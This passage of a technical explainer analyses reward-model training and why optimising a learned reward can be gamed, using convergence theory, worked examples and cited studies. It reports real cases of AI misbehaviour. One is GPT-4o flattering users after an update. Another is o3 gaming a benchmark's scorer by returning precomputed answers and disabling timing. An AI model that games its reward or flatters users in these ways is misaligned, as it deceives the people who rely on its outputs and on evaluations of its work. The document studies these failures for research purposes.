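| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

The margin is a linear function of the scores, so the loss is convex in the scores. It is also convex in the weights θ of a linear head, which computes r = ⟨θ, φ⟩ from a fixed feature vector φ. The margin is then ⟨θ, u⟩, where u is the difference between the two responses' features, and the norm of the gradient is at most ‖u‖.

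If every u has length at most G, the basic inequality applies to a single pass over n comparisons, with any reference head in place of the minimiser. The averaged head's expected loss on new comparisons then exceeds the reference head's by at most DG/√n, where D is the distance from the starting point to the reference head. For 10,000 comparisons, G = 1 and D = 5, this bound is 0.05.

Fine-tuning changes the features too, so the loss is no longer convex. Suppose the margin is ab, the output of the earlier two-parameter network. The loss is 0.018 at (2, 2) and at (−2, −2), but 0.69 at their midpoint, (0, 0).

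### What the comparisons cannot determine

Even for a linear head, the loss need not be strongly convex, because adding the same constant to every score leaves all the margins unchanged. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, remove this freedom by requiring the scores to sum to zero. That is enough only if the comparisons connect all the items. If no item in one group is ever compared with an item in another, the scores in each group can still shift by a different constant, and more comparisons within the groups cannot determine how items in one rank against items in the other.

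Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to each prompt's scores would not change the loss. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another is therefore weak evidence that the first response is better. The two scores are connected only because the model uses the same parameters for both prompts.

The curvature also approaches zero as margins grow, so no positive strong-convexity constant μ holds for every θ. One can restrict θ to a bounded region, but if margins there reach 5, μ may be as small as 0.0066 even when the features have unit scale. The schedule 1/(μt) would then start with a step size of about 150.

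The loss may have no minimiser. If a response has won all its comparisons, raising its score always lowers the loss. A unique finite minimiser exists exactly when, however the responses are divided into two groups, some response in each group has beaten one in the other. Bong and Rinaldo give this condition, which goes back to Zermelo and Ford.

They also prove how much data makes this likely. For 100 items where the best beats the worst 90% of the time, the theorem guarantees a failure probability of at most 20% if every pair is compared twice. If the best beats the worst 99% of the time, the same guarantee requires 19 comparisons per pair.

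Preference datasets are far sparser than this. Many responses appear in only one comparison, so each has either no losses or no wins. A network flexible enough to score every response separately could keep lowering its training loss indefinitely by increasing the margins.

### When every comparison agrees

The simplest case has one feature, and in every comparison the preferred response has one more unit of it. The average loss is then log(1 + e^(−θ)), the earlier example of a loss with no minimiser, so the data determine the sign of θ but not its size.

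The penalty (λ/2)θ² again gives a finite solution, where λθ = 1/(1 + e^θ). Stopping early also limits θ. Gradient descent from zero with small steps satisfies θ + e^θ − 1 ≈ S, where S is the sum of the step sizes, so θ grows only as the logarithm of S.

| λ | Solution θ if all comparisons agree | Predicted probability | Steps of size 0.1 to reach this θ with no penalty | Solution θ if 90% agree |
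|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.4 | 96.6% | about 310 | 2.0 |
| 0.001 | 5.2 | 99.5% | about 1,940 | 2.2 |

The two values of λ give quite different reward scales for the same data, and neither is more correct. The last column shows that disagreement among the human judges would largely determine the scale. If 10% of comparisons go the other way, the unpenalised loss has its minimum at ln 9 ≈ 2.2, and a tenfold change in λ has little effect.

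A small sample may also be unanimous by chance. If a feature truly wins 90% of the time but only ten comparisons involve it, it wins all ten with probability 35%. The regulariser and the stopping time then set that feature's weight, even if thousands of comparisons determine the other weights.

### Error bounds and coverage

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error of a linear head. They assume that the true reward is also linear in the features, with weights θ*, and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. Their estimate θ̂ minimises the loss over heads of length at most B, with weights that sum to zero. Let Σ be the average of uuᵀ over the n comparisons, d the number of features and C a constant. For any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

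(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ̂ − θ*) ≤ C²[(d + ln(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²].

Here the regularisation comes from the length limit B. The number λ appears only because Σ may be singular, and it is not a penalty in the loss.

How tightly the bound limits an error depends on the matrix Σ on the left. If the right side is ε² and the feature differences have mean square s along a principal direction of Σ, the error in that direction is at most ε/√(s + λ). For example, suppose the responses differ by one unit of accuracy in every comparison, but by one unit of politeness in only one comparison in a hundred, independently of accuracy. For negligible λ, the bound on the error in the politeness weight is then ten times the bound for the accuracy weight. If the responses never differ in politeness, s is zero in that direction and the bound never falls below CB, however many comparisons there are.

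The constant γ describes how flat the loss can become. For features of length at most 1, it equals 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)), the curvature at a margin of B. Keeping the first term the same when B rises from 1 to 5 therefore takes about 870 times as many comparisons.

A reward model can have a small average error but a large error on a response that was rarely compared. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which picking the one with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 of true reward in expectation, at every sample size n above one. Subtracting an allowance for uncertainty from each estimate before choosing makes the loss shrink as 1/√n.

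People sometimes rank several responses at once. For InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, OpenAI split each ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove a guarantee of the same form for this method, although a loss for whole rankings is more efficient when data are plentiful.

### One pass through the data

A fine-tuned network can change its features to fit individual comparisons. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models from a language model with 1 billion parameters by updating small added matrices, which had about 2% as many parameters as the model. They used two sets of human preferences, PRISM with 57,900 pairs and COMMUNITY with 137,000.

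Validation loss and accuracy were best after one epoch. After three epochs, accuracy had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on COMMUNITY. The training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch, a sign that the models had memorised examples. The loss already included a term that centres the scores, but this did not prevent the overfitting.

These results fit the theory of single-pass SGD, whose guarantee for new examples holds only through the first epoch. The theory does not imply that accuracy must fall after that.

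To see what the models memorised, Verhoeven and colleagues trained on 25 subsets of each dataset, with every pair included in 20 subsets and left out of five. They compared the predicted probability of the preferred response with and without the pair in training. The gain from including a pair was closely related to how strongly people had preferred one response. The models were memorising easy cases, when ideally they would learn general rules that cover the easy cases and memorise the exceptions.

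Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that widening the margin on easy pairs is a safe way to reduce the loss. This cannot be the whole explanation, because raising a margin from 2 to 5 lowers the loss by only 0.12, while raising a misranked pair's margin from −1 to 1 lowers it by 1.0. On PRISM, the training loss also used people's ratings directly, which may have contributed, but the pattern also appeared on COMMUNITY, where the models had no such ratings.

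On unseen pairs, the models relied heavily on length and on whether a response complied with the request. They had to memorise cases that broke these patterns, such as a preferred one-word answer. A smaller set of runs with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

### Which comparisons dominate training

The Bradley–Terry gradient depends on more than how wrong the model is. For the output layer, its length is exactly

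σ(−m) · ‖h(preferred) − h(rejected)‖,

where h is the network's internal representation of a response. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, derive this and a similar upper bound for the rest of the network. Suppose the model misranks two nearly identical pieces of code, with a margin of −1 and a distance of 1. The gradient has length 0.73. A correctly ranked pair with a margin of 1 and a distance of 10 has a gradient of length 2.7, nearly four times as large.

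They measured this on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Its reasoning pairs, which often differ by a single mistake, had the closest representations and the smallest gradients. Their remedy, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by the distance between its two representations, relative to a running average. They report a gain of over 5% on the reasoning category.

Convex theory suggests that the long gradients are not a mistake in themselves. If the features were fixed and the Bradley–Terry model held exactly, the true scores would minimise the expected loss on each pair, so reweighting the pairs would not change the solution. With plenty of data, the unweighted loss would also give the more precise estimate. The gain from NormBT therefore suggests that training in practice departs from these conditions. For example, the network may be unable to fit all the preferences at once, or training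 may end before it has learned the close pairs.

### Penalties on the scores

Lambert notes that best practices for training reward models are not firmly established, and researchers have proposed several regularisers. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) observe in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* that the output weights keep a length of about 1 throughout training, while the distance between the representations of preferred and rejected responses keeps growing. This growing distance widens the network's margins.

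They add a penalty on the square of the mean score in each batch. This improved accuracy by more than 5% over the plain loss on complex tasks in RM-Bench, another reward-model benchmark. In their tests, the penalty also helped on unseen prompts and on responses from language models that had not contributed to the training data.

As written, this penalty cannot set the reward scale. In the one-feature example, the scores θ/2 and −θ/2 have a mean of zero, so the penalty is zero for every θ and the loss still has no minimiser. The penalty mainly controls the overall level of the scores and, more weakly, the arbitrary constant for each prompt. Hong and colleagues explain the method with a gradient formula that pulls each score towards zero in proportion to its size. That formula is for a penalty on the mean *squared* score, which would keep the margins finite.

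Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, do prove that their loss has a finite optimum. Their model predicts a distribution over the probability that one response wins, and a penalty of weight λ keeps this distribution close to uniform. On each training pair, the best predicted probability for the preferred response is then

(1 + λ)/(1 + 2λ).

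The limit on the model's confidence is 92% for λ = 0.1 and 67% for λ = 1, which correspond to margins of 2.4 and 0.7. As before, the regulariser determines the size of the margins. The paper presents the theorem as a guarantee against over-optimising the reward model, but the theorem limits confidence only on the training pairs, so a model can meet the limit and still rank new responses wrongly.

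### Averaging several reward models

In 2024, Ramé and colleagues proposed WARM, which fine-tunes several reward models from the same pretrained network and averages their weights. As with checkpoints from one run, averaging is safe only if the loss stays low between the models' weights. Starting from the same network makes this more likely. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single reward model.

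For linear heads on the same features, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the scores. Without a penalty, gradient descent never changes the part of θ at right angles to all the feature differences, so that part's random starting value remains as an error. Averaging ten heads with independent starting values reduces this error by a factor of about three (√10 ≈ 3.2). Averaging also reduces errors from the random order of the data.

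Averaging does not remove an error that all the models share. If the comparisons favour long answers, every head learns to favour them, and so does the average. Eisenstein and colleagues found this limit in ensembles, which average scores instead of weights. Ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward-model errors but did not eliminate it, because their members made similar mistakes.

### Responses unlike the training data

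Suppose that in every comparison the preferred response is both more accurate and longer, by one unit each. The heads (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), which list the weight on accuracy and then the weight on length, all give a margin of 3 and therefore the same loss. But given an accurate short answer and an inaccurate long one, again one unit apart on each feature, the first head scores the accurate answer higher by 3, the second scores the long one higher by 3, and the third scores them equally.

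A squared-norm penalty gives the two features equal weights only because they have the same scale. If the length feature were twice as large, the weights would be proportional to (1, 2), and the model would prefer the long, inaccurate answer. The choice between solutions depends on how the network represents the responses, and no comparison in the data helps determine it.

Real data are less extreme, but the same ambiguity shows up in trained models. RM-Bench tests for it by rewriting each response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on about 80,000 public comparisons. The model chose the correct response 87.6% of the time when that response had the richer style, but only 42.4% of the time, worse than guessing, when the wrong response did.

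They then estimated how each training pair affected these accuracies, reweighted the pairs and trained again. Accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on the hard cases but fell by 14.0 on the easy ones, leaving the overall figure almost unchanged. A more detailed version gained 10.2 points on the hard cases and lost 5.6 on the easy ones. Both versions used RM-Bench to choose the weights, and they scored 1.4 and 4.3 points lower on a separate benchmark. Reweighting can shift a model's reliance on style, but someone has to choose the direction using information from outside the training comparisons.

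Rewording the input can change a reward model's scores. *reWordBench* (2025) transforms the inputs of leading reward models in ways that should not affect the ranking, and finds that their performance drops substantially. Training a model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the drop on one difficult set of conversations, and also helped with other kinds of transformation.

Searching deliberately for failures uncovers worse ones. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write poor responses that are unlike the reward model's training data but still score highly. The method reliably found such responses even for a reward model with 340 billion parameters, and adding them to the training data made reward models more robust. Ordinary validation pairs come from much the same sources as the training pairs, so they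 include few such responses. A reward model can therefore have a low validation loss and still score these responses far too highly.

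## If the reward can be gamed, what does convergence guarantee?

Convergence guarantees at most that a policy maximises the reward it receives in training. It does not limit how far that reward can differ from the true one. In the simplest settings, training provably converges to the response that the reward model scores highest, even if that response is bad.

### An error that does not average out

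Let J(θ) be the expected true reward of a policy with parameters θ, and let J̃(θ) be its expected proxy reward. Training takes steps up the gradient of J̃:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η(t) g(t), with E[g(t)] = ∇J(θ(t)) + e(θ(t)).

The error e is the gradient of J̃ − J. Sampling noise has mean zero, so a larger batch reduces it, but e is the same in every batch. If each gradient estimate has noise of standard deviation 1 and a constant error of 0.01, the noise and the error each sum to about 100 over 10,000 steps. Over a million steps, the noise sums to about 1,000 and the error to 10,000.

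The harm from the error depends on how the error changes with θ. For example, suppose the true objective is J(θ) = −½(θ − 1)², which is highest at θ = 1. If the proxy adds bθ, its maximum is at θ = 1 + b, where the true objective is ½b² below its best value. For b = 0.2, the proxy's gradient vanishes at θ = 1.2, so training settles there, with the true objective 0.02 below its best value.

Now suppose the proxy adds cθ² instead. For c below ½, the proxy's maximum moves to θ = 1/(1 − 2c). This is 1.25 for c = 0.1, where the true reward is 0.03 below its maximum, and 5 for c = 0.4, where it is 8 below. For c of ½ or more, the proxy has no maximum. The table shows gradient ascent with very small steps from θ = 0 for c = 0.6.

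| Sum of step sizes | θ | Proxy objective | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1.7 | 2 | 1.9 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 8.6 | 15.5 | −28.8 |
| 10 | 31.9 | 133.5 | −479 |

The proxy and the true objective have the same gradient at θ = 0, so the first steps on the proxy also improve the true objective. The true objective peaks at θ = 1 and then falls without limit, while the proxy keeps rising. If the step sizes of a decaying schedule sum to infinity, as the first Robbins–Monro condition requires, the schedule delays this decline but does not prevent it.

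### What the theory of biased SGD covers

The first example fits an existing theory. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, study SGD on a loss F, which here is −J, with an error that satisfies

‖e‖² ≤ m‖∇F‖² + ζ², where 0 ≤ m < 1.

The error may therefore contain a part that shrinks with the true gradient and a part of fixed size ζ. If F is L-smooth and satisfies the PL condition with constant μ, and the noise has variance at most σ², a small constant step size η brings the expected excess loss down geometrically to at most

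(ζ² + ηLσ²) / (2μ(1 − m)).

Smaller steps reduce the noise term but not the ζ² term. For the proxy error bθ, we have m = 0, ζ = b and μ = 1, so the ζ² term is ½b², the same value found above. If ζ is zero, SGD can still reach the true optimum, because both the gradient and the error are zero there.

With the proxy error cθ², the gradient error is 2cθ and the true gradient has size |θ − 1|. Their ratio approaches 2c far from the optimum, so the condition can hold only if c is below ½. The best choice is then m = 2c, and the bound again equals the true reward lost. The theorem stops applying at c = ½, which is also where the proxy stops having a maximum.

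Weaker assumptions about the gradient estimate do not help. *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD* (Demidovich, Sokolov and colleagues, 2023) compares nine such assumptions. The least restrictive requires only that the average step have a large enough inner product with the true gradient, up to a constant. Even this fails when c is ½ or more, because far from θ = 1 the proxy's steps point away from the true optimum. Adaptive step sizes do not remove the bias either. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation* (2024) proves that Adagrad and RMSProp, two relatives of Adam, converge only up to a term set by the bias.

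Even a gradient error of constant size can leave SGD with no optimum to converge to if the true loss does not rise steeply enough. Ajalloeian and Stich give an example in which the loss equals |x| beyond x = 1 and the gradient error is −2. The gradient estimate is then 1 − 2 = −1, so x grows by the step size η at every step, however small η is. The convex bound with a bias of length b does not rule this out, because its extra term bR applies only if the parameters stay within a distance R of the minimiser.

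Reward gaming resembles the cθ² example. A reward model is most accurate on responses like those in its training data, so its error is usually small near the starting policy and grows as the policy moves away. Since e is the gradient of J̃ − J, it also pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates. Unlike in that example, the proxy reward eventually levels off, because reward models usually give bounded scores, but the true reward can be very low by then.

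### Why policy training is not convex

A loss is convex when its negative, the objective, is concave. The expected reward of a policy is generally not concave, even if the policy is just a table of probabilities. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves this for tasks with several steps. Suppose a policy makes two choices, gets the first right with probability p and the second with probability q, and earns a reward of 1 only if both are right. Its expected reward is pq, which is 0 at (p, q) = (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), but only 0.25 at the midpoint. A concave function with the same endpoint values would be at least 0.5 there.

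If a policy makes only one choice, its expected reward is linear in the probabilities. Language models, however, compute those probabilities from unrestricted numbers called logits, using the softmax function, which makes the probability π(a) of response a proportional to e^θ(a), where θ(a) is its logit. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, show that the expected reward need not be concave in the logits, even for a single choice. With two responses worth 1 and 0, the expected reward is σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), where u is the first response's logit minus the second's. This function is convex for u < 0 and concave for u > 0.

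### The optimum of whatever reward is supplied

Softmax policies nevertheless have a global guarantee. For a single choice, a policy-gradient step changes each logit by

η π(a) (r(a) − r̄),

where r(a) is the reward of response a and r̄ is the policy's current average reward. Responses that score above average become more likely, but a rare response gains slowly however good it is.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and small enough steps, a policy defined by a table of logits converges to the best possible one, even in tasks with many steps. The result assumes that training starts in every possible situation with positive probability. The proof is difficult because the optimal policy is deterministic, so some logits must go to infinity, and because the gradient is close to zero for any nearly deterministic policy, good or bad.

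Their theorem gives no rate, but Mei and colleagues provide one for a single choice. If c is the lowest probability that the best response has during training, the expected reward is within 1/(c²t) of the maximum after t steps of size 2/5. Starting from equal probabilities for K responses, the bound is 5K²/t. For 1,000 responses, the bound takes five million steps to fall to 1, which is already the largest possible gap when rewards lie between 0 and 1. A language model can produce far more than 1,000 responses, though it does not learn each one separately.

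The speed of convergence can depend heavily on the starting point. In an experiment by Mei and colleagues, three responses had rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the policy first moved towards the second-best response and took more than 7,000 steps to leave it. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) construct tasks with many successive decisions where convergence takes exponentially long, even with exact gradients and a favourable start.

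An entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over many responses, makes convergence geometric. It also changes the optimum, as the squared-norm penalty does in the convex theory. With a bonus of weight τ, the policy converges to probabilities proportional to e^(r(a)/τ). For the same three rewards and τ = 0.1, the limiting policy gives the best response only 73% of the time.

*Small steps no more* (2025) proves that, for a single choice with no ties between rewards, the policy still converges to the highest-reward response with probability one when gradients are sampled, at *any* constant step size. SGD on a quadratic with a constant step size would stay at its noise floor, but here the updates shrink as the policy concentrates on one response, and the noise shrinks with them. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025)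 extends the result, under further assumptions, to logits that are linear in a set of features.

All of these theorems concern the reward that the algorithm receives. Suppose a reward model scores the three responses at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, with the worst response scored highest. If the policy starts with equal probabilities, its average true reward is 0.67. The policy then converges to the third response, as the theorem guarantees, and the true reward falls to 0.1.

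### Small gradients and late surprises

The policy gradient can be small before training has finished. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that the gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times s^(2/3), where s is the standard deviation of the reward across the policy's responses to that prompt. If all the likely responses are equally bad, s is close to zero and so is the gradient. In three of the seven text-generation datasets they studied, many prompts had almost no variation in reward although their average reward was low. Adam did not solve the problem, because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, to which these prompts still contribute almost nothing. Training briefly on good answers first helped. On some datasets, using 1% of the prompts for this phase was enough to reach 96% of the reward achieved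 with all of them.

The same effect makes accuracy an incomplete measure of a reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed to raise either the proxy or the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least as the variance of the proxy reward to the power −1/3. A thousandfold lower variance makes this lower bound ten times larger. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly but gives all the likely responses nearly equal scores can therefore train a policy more slowly than a much less accurate one. In the paper's experiments, a proxy with higher variance sometimes gave better results than training on the true reward.

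Slow starts can also hide gaming. Suppose a policy chooses between two responses and gives the worse one a probability of 0.1%, but the reward model scores it higher by 1. With exact gradients and a step size of 0.1, the worse response takes about 5,100 steps to reach a probability of 50%, and the first 4,500 raise it only to 1%. Anyone measuring the true reward during those 4,500 steps would see almost no change, and the policy would then switch to the worse response within several hundred steps.

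### Errors where nobody has looked

Because the policy writes the responses that the reward model scores, the reward model's average error during training is

Σ π(a) (r̂(a) − r(a)),

where r̂ is the score and r the true reward. Training changes the weights π(a), and it raises them most readily where r̂ is high. A validation set, however, keeps the weights of the data that people originally compared.

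Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) show in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low expected error on the data guarantees low *regret*, the amount of true reward that a policy loses compared with the best policy. But for any fixed error above zero, there are data distributions for which a reward model can achieve that error and still have an optimal policy with high regret.

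A reward model with a low average error can still produce a bad policy. Suppose the true reward is 1 for good responses and 0 for one bad response, which makes up 0.1% of the data. A reward model that scores the bad response at 2 and everything else correctly has an average error of only 0.002, but the policy that maximises its score always gives the bad response and has a regret of 1. If every response has a probability of at least p in the data, an average error of ε means that the error on any one response is at most ε/p and the regret is at most 2ε/p. If p is one in a million, guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.00000005. Individual long texts are much rarer than that, so the guarantee is of little practical use unless the reward model generalises well.

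A common formal definition of reward gaming, from Laidlaw and colleagues, allows for the same gap. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) describes it as requiring the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some reference policy. The two may differ by any amount on behaviour the reference policy never produces. Gaming occurs when optimising the proxy gives a policy with less true reward than the reference policy. In the cθ² example, with the starting point as reference, this happens once θ passes 2.

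### Retraining the reward model

Developers can collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model. This creates a loop, because the new reward model changes the policy, which changes the next set of responses. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) studies such loops for any model whose use affects its future data. A *stable point* is a model that is optimal for the data it produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

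"Performative Prediction" proves that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point if ε < γ/β, where γ is the strong-convexity constant of the loss, β bounds how fast its gradient changes with the parameters and the data, and ε bounds how far the data distribution moves per unit change in the parameters. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For example, suppose that retraining sets θ to the mean of the data, and that this mean is 1 + εθ. With ε = 0.5, the stable point is θ = 2, and the distance to it halves every round. With ε = 1.1, the stable point is θ = −10, and the distance to it grows by 10% every round. If the data do not change smoothly with the model, there may be no stable point at all. In one of the paper's examples, retraining alternates between 1 and 0 for ever, although the best value is ½.

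The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the guarantee no longer holds if any of the three assumptions fails. At least two are doubtful for reward models, because the Bradley–Terry loss is not strongly convex without a regulariser and the policy can be extremely sensitive to the scores. If two responses score 1.00 and 0.99, lowering the first score by 0.02 moves the optimal policy entirely from the first response to the second. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that reusing data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge on a broader class of problems.

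*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that retraining can converge to a stable point that is the *worst* model, when each model is judged on the data it would itself produce. For example, if the loss is ½θ² − θz and the data z have mean 0.8θ, each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.8, so θ converges to 0. But the expected loss on a model's own data is ½θ² − 0.8θ² = −0.3θ², which is highest at 0.

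### True reward against proxy reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the two rewards separate. Collecting human judgements throughout training would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled about 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

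They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. (The KL divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.) For best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gain in gold reward fitted the curve

d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it fitted

d(α − β ln d).

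The constants α and β depend on the proxy model and the method. Both curves rise, peak and fall, while the proxy score keeps rising. The cθ² example has exactly the first form, with θ in place of d: its true objective has gained θ(1 − ½θ) since the start, so α = 1 and β = ½. Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less decline. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but peaked after moving about the same distance.

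Gao and colleagues also added a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the policy moves away from its starting distribution. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from that distribution but did not measurably improve the gold score. Its effect was similar to stopping training earlier, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) cites this finding in explaining why some recent projects have dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards.

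The gold model is a network, and its labels contained none of the disagreement found among people. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2023) therefore repeated the experiment with open models and random errors in 25% of the labels, and the gold score again declined. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found similar curves for methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The recurring pattern of a rise followed by a fall matters more than the exact formulas.

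The pattern also appears on problems with clearly defined correct answers. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 500-million-parameter model on school mathematics problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter language model as the judge. Although the judge had access to the correct answers, the policy learned to game it and the true reward collapsed. The gradient norm rose during the collapse, so neither a rising proxy reward nor a large gradient was evidence of real progress.

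### Gaming in large models

OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

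Automatic scoring can also be gamed. The independent evaluator METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in 39 of 128 runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested that this was because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. When asked to speed up a program, o3 wrote code that found and returned the correct answer the scorer had already computed. The code also disabled a step needed for accurate timing. These runs were evaluations, so they are only indirect evidence of what o3's training had rewarded.

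## Can a penalty, smaller steps or early stopping prevent reward gaming?

All three can limit reward gaming by keeping the policy close to its starting point, but this can also limit real improvement. A penalty can make the optimum unique and easier to reach, but it doesn't make the proxy reward more accurate. Some newer penalties penalise responses that were rare at the start much more heavily, because reward models are least reliable there. Setting the strength of even these penalties requires some information about the true reward.

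### The optimum under a KL penalty

Let π₀ be the reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. With a KL penalty of strength β > 0, training maximises

Σ π(a) r̂(a) − β Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π₀(a)),

where r̂ is the proxy reward and the second sum is the KL divergence of π from π₀. The solution is

π*(a) = π₀(a) e^(r̂(a)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, take logarithms, which gives r̂(a) = β ln(π*(a)/π₀(a)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

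β ln Z − β Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π*(a)).

The remaining sum is the KL divergence of π from π*. It is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the only optimum. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) traces this formula to information theory work from 1966 and 1975.

The KL penalty makes this objective strongly concave in the probabilities, just as a squared-norm penalty makes a convex loss strongly convex. It is equivalent to adding β ln π₀(a) to the reward and an entropy bonus of weight β to the objective, so softmax policies again converge geometrically, but to the optimum of the penalised *proxy*.

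Suppose one response, an exploit, has a reference probability of 10⁻⁴ and a proxy reward that is 9 higher than that of every other response. The table shows how often the optimal policy produces the exploit. The last column is for a separate problem, in which a good response has a reference probability of 10% and a proxy reward that is 1 higher than the rest.

| β | Exploit | Good response |
|---|---|---|
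| 2 | 0.9% | 15% |
| 1 | 45% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 99.98% | 45% |

A β of 2 keeps the exploit rare but also allows little improvement. The exploit's share exceeds one half when β falls below about 9/ln(10⁴) = 0.98. Making the exploit a hundred times rarer lowers this threshold only to 0.65, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of the reference probability.

The right β also depends on the scale of the reward model, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, and the comparisons may not determine that scale.

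He, Ye and colleagues (2025) train image generators in *GARDO* and argue that only samples with misleading scores need a penalty. They rank the images in each batch by the proxy reward and by two other reward models. They apply the KL penalty only to the images that the proxy ranks much higher than the other models do, about 10% of the batch. This fails if the other models overrate the same images as the proxy does.

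### Heavy-tailed errors

In the exploit example, a large enough β always works. But *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that no β guarantees a good outcome if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−cx).

Their proof takes a high threshold t and assigns a total probability of c/t to the responses that score above t. Those responses score at least t, so the average reward rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is about (c/t) ln(c/(t·P(t))), where P(t) is the reference probability of a score above t. For t above c, this is less than (c/t) ln(1/P(t)). With heavy tails, ln(1/P(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence tends to zero as t increases.

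For example, let P(t) = 1/t³ and c = 10. With t = 10,000, the average reward rises by about 15 at a KL divergence of 0.02. With t = 1,000,000, the rise is the same but the divergence is only 0.0003. If scores had the exponential tail e^(−t) instead, the same rise would require a divergence of at least 12.

The penalised objective therefore has no maximum under heavy tails, whatever the value of β. Policies almost identical to the reference can have an arbitrarily high proxy reward. If the true reward is light-tailed, these policies are in practice no better than the reference, because the average true reward barely changes when the KL divergence is close to zero.

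The theorem requires the average reward under the reference policy to be finite and the reward to depend only on the finished text. It does not require the error to be independent of the true reward. It shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Bounding the reward rules them out, though this can cause other problems. If a trading agent's rewards are clipped, for instance, a large loss and a catastrophic one can receive the same reward.

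With light tails, the KL penalty can work well if the error is independent of the true reward. The factor e^(r̂/β) then splits into one factor for the true reward and one for the error. If both are normally distributed, with variances s² and v², the optimal policy raises the proxy reward by (s² + v²)/β and the true reward by s²/β. The true reward grows without limit as β falls towards zero. This result needs tails lighter than every exponential, although Kwa and colleagues state it for light tails in general. If the error is exponentially distributed with mean 1, the objective has no maximum for β ≤ 1.

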